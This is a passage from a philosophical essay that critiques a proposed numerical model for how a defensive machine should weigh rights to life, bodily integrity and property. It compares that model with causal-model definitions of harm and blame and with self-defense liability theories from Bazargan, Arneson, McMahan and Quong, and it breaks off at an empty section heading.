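Sweeney anticipates the charge of victim-blaming. He replies that the system is meant to encourage responsibility, which should keep people out of bad situations in future and raise their self-esteem. He adds that adults of reasonable mental capacity always bear some responsibility for the danger they are in. He argues that even a person whose house is in the path of a meteorite could have installed an early-warning system.

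This is a poorly targeted incentive, because when someone is fully in harm's way, culpability accounts for at most 100 of the million units, and the other 999,900 are lost however careful the person was. Sweeney could reply that people have an incentive to avoid dangerous places because they keep more of their rights by doing so. But a person who might be killed by a trolley already has an excellent reason to stay off the tracks, and someone who ignores it is unlikely to be moved by the thought of counting for less in a machine's calculation. Neither the woman on the path nor someone whom a villain throws onto the track could have responded to any incentive. The model reduces the villain's rights for throwing the victim, but it also reduces the victim's rights and does nothing to restore them.

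### What happens if nobody intervenes

To decide who is already in harm's way, a machine has to predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. In the trolley case, if the switch points along the main track, the machine lets five people die rather than kill the workman. If it points along the side track, the workman is the one with an exposure of 1, and the machine lets him die rather than kill five. So the number of deaths depends on how the last person to use the switch left it. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has to accept something like this, and many people do.

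The default is harder to identify when other people are about to act. Suppose a passer-by has his hand on the lever and will certainly pull it to save the five. If his pulling it is part of the normal course of events, the workman will die unless the machine does something, so the workman's exposure is 1 and his right weighs perhaps 50. If the pull instead counts as an intervention, the workman is safe by default and his right might weigh tens of thousands, even though the trolley, the switch and the people are the same.

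Sweeney's wording, "if no one intervenes", suggests leaving the passer-by out of the default. But the driver in *Attacker* also has to act, because he will hit you only if he keeps turning the wheel. If the default left out his steering, you would not be in harm's way. So the model has to include attackers' future actions but exclude rescuers'. It would have to classify people as attackers or rescuers before it could calculate anyone's exposure, and the man at the lever is both, since he is rescuing five people and about to kill one.

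Any account that measures harm or danger against "what would otherwise have happened" must specify which alternative to use. This is called a baseline problem.

### Harm in causal models

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) face the same problem in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where they try to define harm precisely enough for autonomous systems. They start from the counterfactual comparative account, a simple and popular definition under which an act harms people if they would have been better off without it.

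This account fails when something else was about to cause the same outcome. In one example, a military drone bombs what may be a rebel camp but turns out to be a camp of refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill anyway. The refugees would have been no better off without the bomb, yet it seems obvious that the drone harmed them. The account also counts some failures to benefit as harm. In another example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. The account implies that Batman harmed Robin, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman only failed to benefit him.

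The repair has two parts. The first is a better test of causation, which uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. To find what would have happened under a different act, one changes the value of the variable for the act and recalculates the rest. Beckers and colleagues also let some other variables keep their actual values. In the drone case, one can hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees. If the drone then drops no bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. The test is contrastive, meaning that it determines whether one act *rather than another* caused one outcome *rather than another*.

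The other part is a default utility, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well off the person would be by the relevant standard. Robin's default is life without new golf clubs. If he were Batman's caddy and received a set every season, his default would plausibly include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

An act then harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms the person if it also meets a third:

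- **H1.** The person's actual outcome has a utility below the default.
- **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** The alternative would not actually have led to an outcome worse than the one that occurred.

The main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had carried on, it would have injured him much more severely. The model gives Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. Its main equations are

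hits fence = steers into fence

hits car = car in lane and not (hits fence)

In reality, the car steers into the fence, doesn't hit the other car, and leaves Bob with a utility of 0.5. If the programmer changes only the steering, the equations give a collision with the stationary car and a utility of 0, so on the counterfactual account steering into the fence did not harm Bob. But under H2 we can hold "hits car" at its actual value, "no". Then not steering into the fence leaves Bob unhurt with a utility of 1, so steering into it caused the injury. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 also holds, because 0.5 is below 1, and the car therefore harmed him.

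The car did not strictly harm Bob, because carrying on would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore say that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. If he could have done so, adding "alert Bob" to the model as a third option makes the harm strict. The definition shows that they disagree about which options belong in the model, but it doesn't settle who is right.

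Sweeney would give Bob an exposure of 1. The causal model represents that exposure as the outcome of carrying on, which prevents the harm from being strict. The default utility is a separate number, and it stays at 1 however close Bob is to crashing. Keeping the two separate improves on a single number for exposure, because a person can be in great danger and still be entitled to safety. The refugees show this even more clearly. They were certain to die, but the bomb still strictly harmed them, since the alternative was no worse than what happened.

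A causal model could also supply a cleaner definition of exposure:

h = the probability that the person suffers the harm if the machine does nothing

This approach would require models that attach probabilities to the background conditions. Beckers and colleagues describe such models, though they don't propose the approach itself. It handles the lifeguard case well, because the woman's exposure falls as her chance of rescue rises. It also removes the need to sort people into attackers and rescuers, since the model predicts what all of them will do. The man on the footbridge would usually have an exposure of about 0, because nobody but the machine is going to push him, and most of Sweeney's scale of trap doors and catapults would disappear.

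But predicting everyone's behaviour brings back the problem with the passer-by. If he is certain to pull the lever, the workman's exposure is 1, and the workman's right to life loses nearly all its weight because the passer-by has decided to kill him. "The machine does nothing" is also unclear when the machine is already steering, since it could mean carrying straight on, braking or releasing the controls.

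An earlier account by Richens, Beard and Thompson compares what an agent did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never cause harm. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, even if prescribing it was the right thing to do. Using a default utility avoids this problem, because that utility need not be the result of any particular action.

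Someone still has to choose the default utility. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe and regard the flexibility as an advantage. Failing to tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may just have different defaults. This flexibility is sensible for describing disagreements, but a machine has to act on a particular default. The obvious default for the workman on the side track is that he is entitled to live, and treating the drowning woman as any less entitled would need justification from a theory of rights.

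The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas Sweeney needs amounts of harm. In a companion paper on measuring harm, the same three researchers extend the definition to uncertain outcomes and to groups of people. They warn that the obvious method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give counterintuitive answers. Sweeney's decision rule also sums across people, and his equation offers no alternative.

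## Measuring culpability and blame

To decide whose harm to prevent, a machine needs to know more than who will be hurt and how badly. Most people would also ask who created the danger. But a person can cause a threat without being responsible for it, and can be responsible for it without being culpable, so a single number for "culpability" could represent causation, responsibility or culpability itself.

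Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, uses a series of cases to distinguish causing a threat, being responsible for it, and being culpable for it. A man thrown onto a bystander by a tornado causes a threat but isn't responsible for it, because he has done nothing. A woman answers her phone, not knowing that someone has rigged it to set off a bomb. She acts freely, but Bazargan holds that she isn't responsible either, because answering a phone is not a risky type of act. A careful driver on her way to the cinema loses control when her well-maintained car fails, and the car heads toward a child in a front yard. She is slightly responsible, because she chose to drive and was in a position to know that even safe driving endangers other people, but she isn't culpable, because the risk was reasonable. A driver who doesn't look at the road is both responsible and culpable.

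Bazargan places responsibility and culpability on one scale. A person who merely causes a threat is at zero. People rank higher the more their conduct shows a willingness to risk violating other people's rights for their own ends, and they become culpable once they also fail to give moral reasons their due weight.

Where the careful driver falls on this scale depends on how we describe what she did. Driving in general carries a non-negligible chance of killing someone, but the chance that a safe driver in a well-maintained car will kill a child in a front yard after an unforeseen mechanical failure is negligible. On that narrower description, she is in the same position as the woman with the phone. Bazargan thinks it leaves out the many other ways safe driving can hurt people. That seems right, but a program would need a list of risky activities, and whoever wrote the list would be deciding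 who counts as responsible.

Sweeney's culpability input, c, is separate from his blameworthiness levels. He says someone could be 99% culpable for being in danger and have almost no blameworthiness, if they had mostly been unlucky. The blameworthiness levels are closer to Bazargan's scale, which does not apply to c.

### What makes a person liable

On the simplest view, a person may be killed in self-defense just for causing a threat, whether or not they are at fault. Thomson held that a victim may kill an innocent attacker, or even someone falling toward her, just as she may kill a villain. Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, tests this view by varying the number of people the victim would have to kill to save her life. He thinks she may kill almost any number of villains, even a whole army, though surely not a billion. If she may kill innocent attackers at all, he thinks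 she may kill only a few, and perhaps only one falling person. If he is right that these limits differ, then fault affects how many people she may kill.

This is a good argument for basing liability on culpability, although not everyone shares the intuitions behind it. Arneson notes that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff thinks a victim may kill any number of innocent attackers.

Under Arneson's principle of "fault forfeits first", when someone has to die and one person is significantly more at fault for the situation than anyone else, that person should be the one who dies. This can single out people who threaten nobody. Suppose you are driving up a mountain road and an innocent person in an armoured vehicle is about to smash into you. You can blow up the vehicle, or swerve onto the shoulder and hit a man who wants you dead and is throwing harmless snowballs at your car. Arneson thinks you are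 not allowed to blow up the vehicle, because you could hit the man instead.

The principle also applies to victims. In Arneson's version of *Falling Person*, a spectator ignores warning signs and stands below a cliff, hoping to watch a climber fall. When one falls towards him, he may not vaporise her to save himself, because she is skilled and took a reasonable risk. This is the closest parallel in the philosophical literature to Sweeney's c, since the spectator loses protection by being at fault for his own danger. But his loss of protection depends on how his fault compares with the climber's, whereas c lowers the weight of a person's right to life regardless of who else is involved.

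Cases in which nobody is at fault are hard for a culpability account. The careful driver and the child in the yard are equally blameless, and Arneson suggests that the fair solution in such cases is ideally a coin toss. A machine following this advice would let the car hit the child half the time. Many people would find that hard to accept, since only the driver chose to take a risk.

That difference is the best argument for McMahan's account, on which responsibility is enough for liability. Someone has to be harmed, and it is fairer for the harm to fall on the person who took the risk. The driver is therefore liable even though she did nothing wrong given the evidence she had. Rodin and Ferzan both find it implausible that someone who has met every fair moral demand has forfeited her right to life.

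McMahan's account has more trouble when many people are liable. Suppose ten careful drivers, each with a separate mechanical failure, are heading for the same pedestrian. Virtually everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill all ten to save her. But each driver is liable, and if killing one is proportionate, it is hard to see why killing the next is not. McMahan replies that each death leaves a "residual injustice". If the harm were divisible, each driver would bear only a small share of it, so killing a driver imposes more than a fair share, and enough of these excesses can outweigh the pedestrian's claim. Bazargan objects that McMahan can't say this, because if each driver is liable to all of the harm, killing them does them no injustice and leaves no excesses to add up.

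Quong bases liability on how people treat each other's moral status. As Bazargan describes his account, someone who treats another person as lacking certain fundamental rights is liable to defensive harm, even if the mistake was reasonable. The homeowner who aims at the murderer's innocent twin is therefore liable, because she intends to shoot a man who still has his right to life. The careful driver, who intends no harm to anyone, is not liable.

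One of Quong's arguments concerns a person acting under threat. Carl will break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's legs. Albert is less than fully culpable, but it seems permissible to kill him if nothing else will save Betty's life. Quong argues that if liability varied with culpability, Albert's reduced culpability should protect him. Bazargan replies that a fully culpable attacker might be liable to something worse than death, such as torture followed by death, so Albert could be liable to less than that and still be liable to be killed.

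The careful driver is the hard case for Quong's account when the defender is a stranger. If the driver isn't liable, and only the child may give extra weight to the child's own life, a machine at the roadside might have to let the driver kill the child.

### A graded rule

Bazargan's own rule makes liability a matter of degree:

most harm a person is liable to = responsibility × harm she threatens

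Any harm beyond what a person is liable to needs a lesser-evil justification. Suppose the careful driver and a pedestrian in her path each have 60 years to live, and the driver's responsibility is 0.1, so she is liable to a harm about as bad as losing 6 years of life. Killing her would take 60 years, and the other 54 would need a lesser-evil justification.

An ordinary lesser-evil justification falls far short of permitting a machine to take the 54 years that the driver is not liable to lose. Under Bazargan's illustrative threshold, the harm prevented must be ten times the harm inflicted, so the machine would have to save 540 years, but the pedestrian would lose only 60.

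Bazargan therefore discounts the driver's excess harm. Whichever of the two dies suffers more than she is liable to, but the pedestrian's death is also unfair because somebody more responsible escapes. Bazargan argues that this discount does not count the driver's responsibility twice, because her liability depends only on what she did, while the discount depends on a comparison between her and the pedestrian.

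He doesn't say how large the discount should be. In this example, it would have to reduce the excess harm to at most a ninth of its normal weight. If it reduces the weight to a tenth, 54 years of benefit are enough to justify the 54 excess years, so the machine may kill one driver to save the pedestrian. Killing two drivers would require 108 years of benefit, so the machine may not do that. The rule handles the ten drivers well because each death infringes a right and the infringements add up.

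There is a complication, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to program this. The rule really compares the driver with someone *fully culpable* for a tenth of the harm, and a culpable attacker may be liable to more harm than he threatens. Bazargan supposes, again as an illustration, that full culpability multiplies liability by ten. The careful driver's position then depends on this multiplier:

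| Multiplier for full culpability | Harm she is liable to | Excess harm | Weight the excess must fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 54 years | 1/9 |
| 5 | 30 years | 30 years | 1/5 |
| 10 | 60 years | none | no discount needed |

Bazargan's example uses a multiplier of ten and a driver who is 5% responsible, which leaves half of the harm of killing her unjustified. He counts people between 5% and 10% as minimally responsible and means to show that they are not liable to death, but his illustrative figures imply that a driver at 10% is fully liable. He also says that we could measure responsibility only coarsely, perhaps in steps of five or ten percentage points. Here, a single five-point step raises the justified share of the harm from half to all of it. This doesn't refute the rule, since he could choose a smaller multiplier, but it shows that the constants would settle many cases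 before anyone had measured the driver's responsibility.

Under the rule, the number of victims also affects liability itself, which is relevant to machines. Suppose a driver carrying volatile materials takes every precaution, but her cargo is about to explode and kill 20 people. If she is 5% responsible, she is responsible for the equivalent of one death, and Bazargan accepts that she is liable to be killed.

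The purpose of a journey also matters. If the careful driver were a paramedic answering a call, Bazargan would not permit a third party to kill her, even if no patient depended on her arrival. We all benefit from ambulances and so accept some of the risk they bring. The gap in responsibility between the paramedic and the child is therefore too small to justify killing the paramedic. A machine would have to treat two identical mechanical failures differently because one of the vehicles was an ambulance.

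### Blame from beliefs, alternatives and costs

None of these philosophers explains how to calculate a degree of responsibility. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a formula for a similar quantity, degree of blameworthiness, using the same kind of causal model that Halpern and his colleagues later used to define harm. Roughly, the formula assigns people blame for an outcome to the extent that they could have made it less likely without an unreasonable burden.

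Take an act *a*, an alternative *b* and a bad outcome. The first step is to find how much more likely the act made the outcome:

difference = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*))

The second step reduces this if the alternative would have cost more:

blame relative to *b* = difference × (N − max(cost of *b* − cost of *a*, 0)) / N

An action's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value obtained by comparing it with each available alternative. N is larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The definition includes costs because we don't usually blame a man for failing to save someone if he would have died doing so.

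Suppose that in *Distracted Driver*, the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.9 if the driver keeps looking at his phone and 0.1 if he looks up. Looking up costs him 10 units and N is 100. His degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 90/100 = 0.72.

A person's degree of blame depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A driver who didn't look up may have thought the road was clear. By his own estimate, looking up would have made no difference, so his blame would be about 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by letting users of the formula put in the beliefs a person *should* have had. Their examples are a drunk driver who thinks he is safe and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings.

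That is sensible, but it leaves open when he should have had them. If he had looked up as the light changed, he would have seen a pedestrian and estimated his chance of hitting her at 0.9. When he first picked up the phone, a reasonable estimate might have been 0.001, and his blameworthiness would be below that. Most people would say that picking up the phone was seriously wrong, and would not think it about a thousand times less serious than failing to look up.

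The formula gives the careful driver a blameworthiness of at most a millionth, because staying at home might have lowered her chance of killing someone by only one in a million, and she would have missed the film. Bazargan assigns her a responsibility of 0.05 to 0.1. The two figures are compatible because his measures responsibility, and he doesn't think she is to blame at all. But a programmer can't simply put the formula's output into Bazargan's rule.

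Suppose Jones is about to poison Smith, and if he doesn't, Black is certain to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Nothing Jones does will make Smith's death less likely, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0, although he intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and point out that we can rarely be certain of such things in real life. It may be reasonable as a measure of who deserves blame for an outcome. But if a machine can save Smith only by killing Jones, and it multiplies the threatened harm by Jones's blameworthiness, it will treat him as liable to no harm, even though he is an ordinary murderer on every account in the previous sections.

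Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility and define intention separately, so they aren't committed to any such rule. They say that an agent who pulls the lever in the trolley problem is fully blameworthy for the workman's death. But they also report that most people find pulling the lever reasonable, so "blameworthy" here can't mean that the agent acted wrongly.

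### Dividing blame within a group

The formula gives odd results when many people contribute to the same harm. Suppose 100 fishermen live by a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Since no fisherman could have changed the outcome by himself, each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although the group is plainly to blame.

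Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with the group instead. They compare the actual probability of the bad outcome with the probability if the group had coordinated, and reduce the difference according to what coordinating would have cost:

group blame = difference × (N − max(extra cost of coordinating, 0)) / N

The group's degree of blame is again the highest value over everything it could feasibly have done. The group's blame is low if the fishermen have no common language, because coordination is then very difficult, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines.

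The next problem is how to share this blame out. Friedenberg and Halpern require that individual shares add up to the whole group's blame, and that swapping people's names changes nothing. They also require that someone who contributes at least as much to every possible group's blame in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share. The economist H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only one method meets all three conditions. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. For a group of M people, person *j*'s share is

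sum over every subgroup G that contains *j* of [(|G| − 1)! × (M − |G|)! / M!] × [blame of G − blame of G without *j*]

where |G| is the number of people in the subgroup. With two people, both weights are 1/2, so

A's share = ½ × (blame of A alone) + ½ × (blame of both − blame of B alone)

Suppose the distracted driver has a passenger, who is holding up the phone to show him a video. The chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.9. The driver could lower it to 0.1 by looking at the road, and the passenger could lower it to 0.5 by putting the phone away. Each change costs 10 units, and N is still 100. If both act, the chance falls to 0 and the total cost is 20.

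| Subgroup | Difference | Cost factor | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Passenger alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The driver's share is ½ × 0.72 + ½ × (0.72 − 0.36) = 0.54, and the passenger's is ½ × 0.36 + ½ × (0.72 − 0.72) = 0.18. These add up to 0.72, as they should.

The passenger's share seems about right, but the driver's blame has fallen from 0.72 to 0.54, even though he did the same thing and could have prevented the collision just as easily. A court dividing the pedestrian's medical bills might well want shares that sum to a fixed total. But if a machine used these figures to decide how much harm the driver is liable to, he would be better protected because someone else was careless too.

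The result is worse when the blame is divided among attackers. If twenty conspirators play equal parts in pushing a boulder off a cliff towards a victim, and the group's blame is 1, each one's share is 1/20. The graded rule would then make each murderer liable to a twentieth of a death. Bazargan discusses this case and says that conspirators' shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. Each of them can be fully responsible for the murder, and Anglo-American criminal law treats them that way.

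The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients. Friedenberg and Halpern say he would probably reject the requirement that individual shares of blame add up to the group's total. They also discuss legal cases in which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of several defendants, and suggest that this rule is based on more than blame.

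Sweeney makes a similar distinction in a forum comment. If he and two others pushed a car off a cliff, he might owe a third of the damages, but whether he should feel responsible in his conscience depends on whether he contributed significantly to at least some of the damage, no matter how many others were pushing. This second kind of responsibility, which isn't divided among the people pushing, is better for a model of defence. Sweeney has said that his idea of blameworthiness differs from Friedenberg and Halpern's and that he planned to explain how in a later post.

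The Shapley division can also assign blame to people who behaved well. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that votes down a bill everyone thinks should pass. On one set of assumptions, a member who voted no has a blameworthiness of about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has about 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. This is defensible as a judgement about committees, but it would be alarming in a robot using these scores to decide whom to injure, since a bystander who could have shouted a warning to the driver would also have a positive score.

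### Two drivers compared

Suppose a stranger's machine can save one pedestrian only by steering a car into a barrier, which will hurt the driver as badly as the car would have hurt the pedestrian. The accounts recommend the following:

| Account | Distracted driver | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson: causing the threat is enough | Steer | Steer |
| Arneson: culpability comes first | Steer | Ideally, toss a coin |
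| McMahan: responsibility is enough | Steer | Steer |
| Quong: treating others as lacking rights | Probably steer | Do not steer |
| Bazargan: graded liability plus lesser evil | Steer | Steer, and compensate the driver |
| Sweeney's equation | Do not steer | Do not steer |

Quong's entry for the distracted driver is uncertain because the driver doesn't mean to hit anyone, but by driving without looking he does seem to treat pedestrians as if they had no right to his attention. The entry for Arneson assumes that the driver wasn't making a conscientious effort to take care, since culpability in Arneson's account depends on that effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula isn't in the table because it gives a degree of blame rather than a verdict.

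The philosophers write about the careful driver because they disagree about her. They largely agree about the distracted driver, whereas Sweeney's verdict on him depends on the number of pedestrians.

### Liability and lesser evil on one scale

Sweeney could reply that Bazargan also lets the number of victims affect liability, as in the case of the exploding cargo. In fact the resemblance is closer than it looks. For serious harms, Sweeney's equation for injuries and his decision rule together let a machine harm someone when

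harm to the person < (1 / weight) × total harm prevented

This has the same form as Bazargan's rule, with 1/weight in place of responsibility. The distracted driver's weight is capped at about 3, so the machine treats him as about a third responsible. It may do him up to a third of the harm he threatens when one pedestrian is at risk, and the full harm when four are. This is a slightly lenient but respectable theory of graded liability.

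However, Sweeney applies the same inequality to people who have threatened nobody. For someone completely outside the danger, 1/weight is one in a million. Nobody thinks an uninvolved person is one-millionth responsible for other people's troubles, so in this case the number can only be a lesser-evil threshold.

A man who has climbed onto a railway track for a dare, with a train coming, has an exposure of 1. If his culpability for being there is 0.97, the weight of his right to life is 3, almost exactly the same as the distracted driver's. The machine would kill either man to save four strangers. But the driver is about to run the strangers over, and the man on the track has done nothing to them. On McMahan's account, only the driver is liable, so killing him to save a single victim may be permissible, while killing the man on the track to save four is not. Quong warns against confusing liability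 with what is permissible all things considered, and a single weight makes that confusion hard to avoid.

The justification matters even when the machine does the right thing, because it determines whether anyone owes the distracted driver compensation and whether he may defend himself.

Liability also affects what other machines may do. Suppose the distracted driver's car has its own defensive system, and a stranger's machine tries to take control and steer him into the barrier. Whether his system may resist depends on whether he is liable, which can't be determined from a weight of 3.

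A related problem is Sweeney's use of the term "violation". He says that a villain loses the right to bodily integrity up to a proportionate limit, and that a defender who inflicts more pain than this violates the right. Proportionate defence therefore isn't a violation. But his equation, which is meant to weigh rights violations, gives proportionate killing a small weight rather than none. Either proportionate killing does violate a right, or the equation measures something else.

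He does set the weight to zero when the defender destroys a villain's property within the proportionate limit, but not when the defender kills the villain. In a footnote, he explains that a person "loses" a right when its weight falls to the low value for their level of blameworthiness. That makes the usage consistent, but it means a villain who has lost a right still has a small part of it.

The small remainder has some merit because it rules out needless killing and limits how many villains the machine may kill to save one victim. Arneson also thinks that fault doesn't make unnecessary killing permissible and that there is some limit on numbers, though his limit is higher than Sweeney's. But a machine could get both results without treating the defender as violating the villain's rights, by counting any harm to a person against an action and recording separately whether the harm infringes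 a right.

This suggests a fairly simple repair, in which the model returns one number for the harm a person is liable to for the sake of these particular victims and another for the weight of any harm beyond that. Suppose the distracted driver is liable to 40% of the pedestrian's injury, and the barrier would hurt him as badly as the car would hurt her. The machine would record 0.4 as liability and look for a lesser-evil justification for the remaining 0.6, discounted because he is more responsible than she is. If it steered him into the barrier, the record would show how much compensation he was owed. For the man on the railway track, the first number would be 0, and his foolishness in climbing onto the track could lower only the second.

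## Proportionality, lesser harms and small risks

Most attackers threaten a harm less serious than death, or only a risk of death. To work out how much harm such people are liable to, a machine has to compare a punch with a broken arm, a bruise with a stolen bicycle, and a small risk of death with a certain one.

Sweeney adapts his equation for the right to life to cover injuries and property:

weight of an injury = 1,000,000 × s × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

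weight of property damage = 10,000 × v × (1 − hₚ × cₚ) / (1 + 9,999 × hₚ)

Here s is the severity of the injury and v is the value of the property, both on a scale where a typical life is worth about 1. The exposure hₚ is the property's, not its owner's, and cₚ is the owner's culpability for the property being there. Sweeney says v may have to include sentimental value and how much the owner's survival depends on the property.

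If letting a harm happen weighs only as much as the harm itself, the rest of each equation is a multiplier. It gives how many times worse it is to inflict a harm than to let an equal one happen:

| Whose body or property | Injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could put it in harm's way (h = 0) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Somebody could, with great difficulty (h = 0.001, c = 0.5) | about 90,900 | about 909 |
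| Already in harm's way through no fault of the owner | 100 | 1 |
| Belongs to an attacker who planned the attack | 0.001 | 0 |

The last row applies only while the defence stays proportionate.

### Small harms to uninvolved people

Suppose a machine can stop a child from scalding her hand only by stepping on a stranger's foot. If the scald is 100 times as bad as the hurt foot, most people would want the machine to do it. But under the injury equation the stranger's multiplier is about 90,900, so the machine lets the child scald her hand.

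Threshold deontology holds that harming an uninvolved person is wrong unless enough is at stake. Welfare economics, in its basic form, has no such threshold. The legal scholars Zamir and Medina explain in *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law* (2017) that it gives no intrinsic value to a prohibition on actively harming people. Their earlier book, *Law, Economics, and Morality*, proposed adding moral constraints to economic models and using a mathematical threshold function to determine whether an act that infringes a constraint is permissible. They applied this approach to contract law, free speech, legal paternalism and the fight against terrorism, and defended it against three critics in *Law, Economics, and Morality: Response to Critiques* (2011).

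Two simple threshold functions are

fixed margin: harm prevented − harm done > K

multiplier: harm prevented > M × harm done

Neither a fixed margin nor a fixed multiplier works well across the whole range of harms. A margin small enough to let the machine tread on a stranger's foot would also let it kill one person to save two. A multiplier large enough to forbid that killing may also forbid treading on the foot. A better function would probably use a multiplier that rises with the severity of the harm done, from modest for a bruise to enormous for a death. Sweeney uses the same multiplier for both.

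He can also reach the right answer about the scald by classifying it as a more serious kind of harm than the trodden foot. That depends on his lexical levels, which also limit what a machine may do to attackers.

### The attacker who stubs a toe

In Sweeney's example of a minor attack, a villain is about to stub someone's toe on purpose. Sweeney sets the proportionate limit at a multiple of the pain the villain threatens. He suggests this proportionality factor might be 10, 100 or 1,000, but does not choose one. With several victims, the machine adds up their pain before applying the factor.

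Suppose a stubbed toe causes 1 unit of pain and the factor is 100. If the villain planned the attack, hurting him by 100 units weighs 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This is less than the weight of 1 for letting the toe be stubbed, so the machine may hurt him. At 101 units the defence is disproportionate, and Sweeney has the machine use the villain's actual exposure and culpability instead, which raises the weight to about 9.2 million.

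The proportionality factor has less effect than it seems to, because the decision rule already limits how much harm the machine can do. Without any factor, the machine would hurt this villain only while 0.001 × harm was below 1, or up to 1,000 units. For a villain who acted on the spur of the moment, the multiplier is 0.01 and the limit is 100 units. A factor of 1,000 would therefore change practically nothing for either villain, and a factor of 100 would matter only for the villain who planned ahead.

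The jump at the limit matters more when the threat is serious. In *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, Quong (2013) describes a case in which Albert, acting under duress, is about to break Betty's arm, a harm of 30 units. She can stop him only by inflicting 90 units on him, but his duress has reduced the harm he is liable to from 90 units to 80. If she has to respect this limit, she must suffer 30 units to spare Albert an excess of 10, which seems perverse.

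Quong uses the case to argue against the view that an attacker's liability varies with his responsibility, but any sharp limit raises the same difficulty. McMahan has proposed justifying the excess harm separately, as Bazargan's graded rule does, because inflicting those 10 units is a lesser evil than letting Betty suffer 30. This works if preventing three times the excess harm is enough to justify inflicting it. Sweeney's machine can't use this justification, because even if it counted only the 10 excess units, it would multiply them by about 90,900.

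### Killing someone to save a finger

Quong's basic example of disproportionate defence is killing Albert to stop him from breaking your finger. At one point he supposes that the broken finger is 10 units of harm and Albert's death is 1,000. Death is then exactly 100 times the threatened harm, so a factor of 100 or 1,000 would let Sweeney's machine kill Albert. The decision rule wouldn't prevent this either if Albert planned the attack, because his death would weigh 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, against 10 for the finger.

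Sweeney's rule that defensive harm may not cross a lexical boundary can save Albert. His list of breaches has two tiers. The lower tier, level 0, includes lying, causing minor pain and all damage to property. The upper tier, level 1, includes killing and torturing people, and always takes priority. So a machine may not kill a thief to stop a theft, however valuable the property is. If an attacker threatens pain at level 0, the machine may respond only with pain at level 0, even if the factor would allow more.

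Stealing a starving person's last food is still a level 0 theft, but it also puts that person's life at risk. Sweeney has the machine count this risk separately, at level 1.

Whether Albert is safe therefore depends on which level a broken finger belongs to. Sweeney describes how one might locate the boundary using pain that lasts an hour:

| Pain level, for an hour | Confidence that it belongs at level 1 |
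|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 99% |

These figures are only an illustration, but a broken finger could easily hurt at 6 for an hour. Both the broken finger and Albert's death would then belong almost entirely at level 1, and the boundary would no longer protect him. A smaller factor would protect him, but Sweeney also wants the machine to be able to kill an attacker who poses only a small risk of death, and that requires a very large factor.

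### Why an attacker may suffer more than he threatens

An alternative is to allow the victim to do no more harm than the attacker threatens. Quong calls this the equivalence principle and thinks it is too strict, since many people believe a victim may kill to avoid being raped or paralysed.

It also leaves out facts about the attacker. In one of Quong's cases, Albert is lost in thought and misses a sign warning that his next step could start a rockslide, which will break Betty's leg. In another, he pushes the rocks at her in revenge. In both cases, Carl can stop him only by tackling him. Quong thinks Carl may do more harm to the vengeful Albert. Sweeney's model also permits more harm to him, but the difference is very large. If being lost in thought counts as "highly distracted", Carl's machine may give the careless Albert an injury about a third as bad as a broken leg. Without a proportionality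 factor, it could give the vengeful one an injury up to a thousand times as bad.

Quong's own account bases proportionality on the stringency of the threatened right, meaning how hard that right is to override. Stringency depends on how severe the harm would be, how the right reflects its holder's moral status, and how the harm would come about. For example, the right against intentional harm is more stringent than the right against accidental harm, which explains why the vengeful Albert is liable to more harm.

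Quong argues that the permitted harm must exceed the threatened one because the attacker would both harm and *wrong* his victim, while she only harms him. If she could inflict no more than an equal harm, she could only do something less serious to him than he threatens to do to her. This is a good reason for a factor above 1, but it gives no reason for choosing 10 over 1,000, and Quong doubts that the permitted excess can be analyzed precisely.

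Another explanation of the limit doesn't depend on the attacker's rights. *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense* (Steinhoff, 2015) bases proportionality on a duty to take reasonable precautions against violating the rights of innocent people. A programmer who accepted this would have a reason to choose a lower factor for a machine that often mistakes innocent people for attackers.

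### Vallentyne's numerical limit

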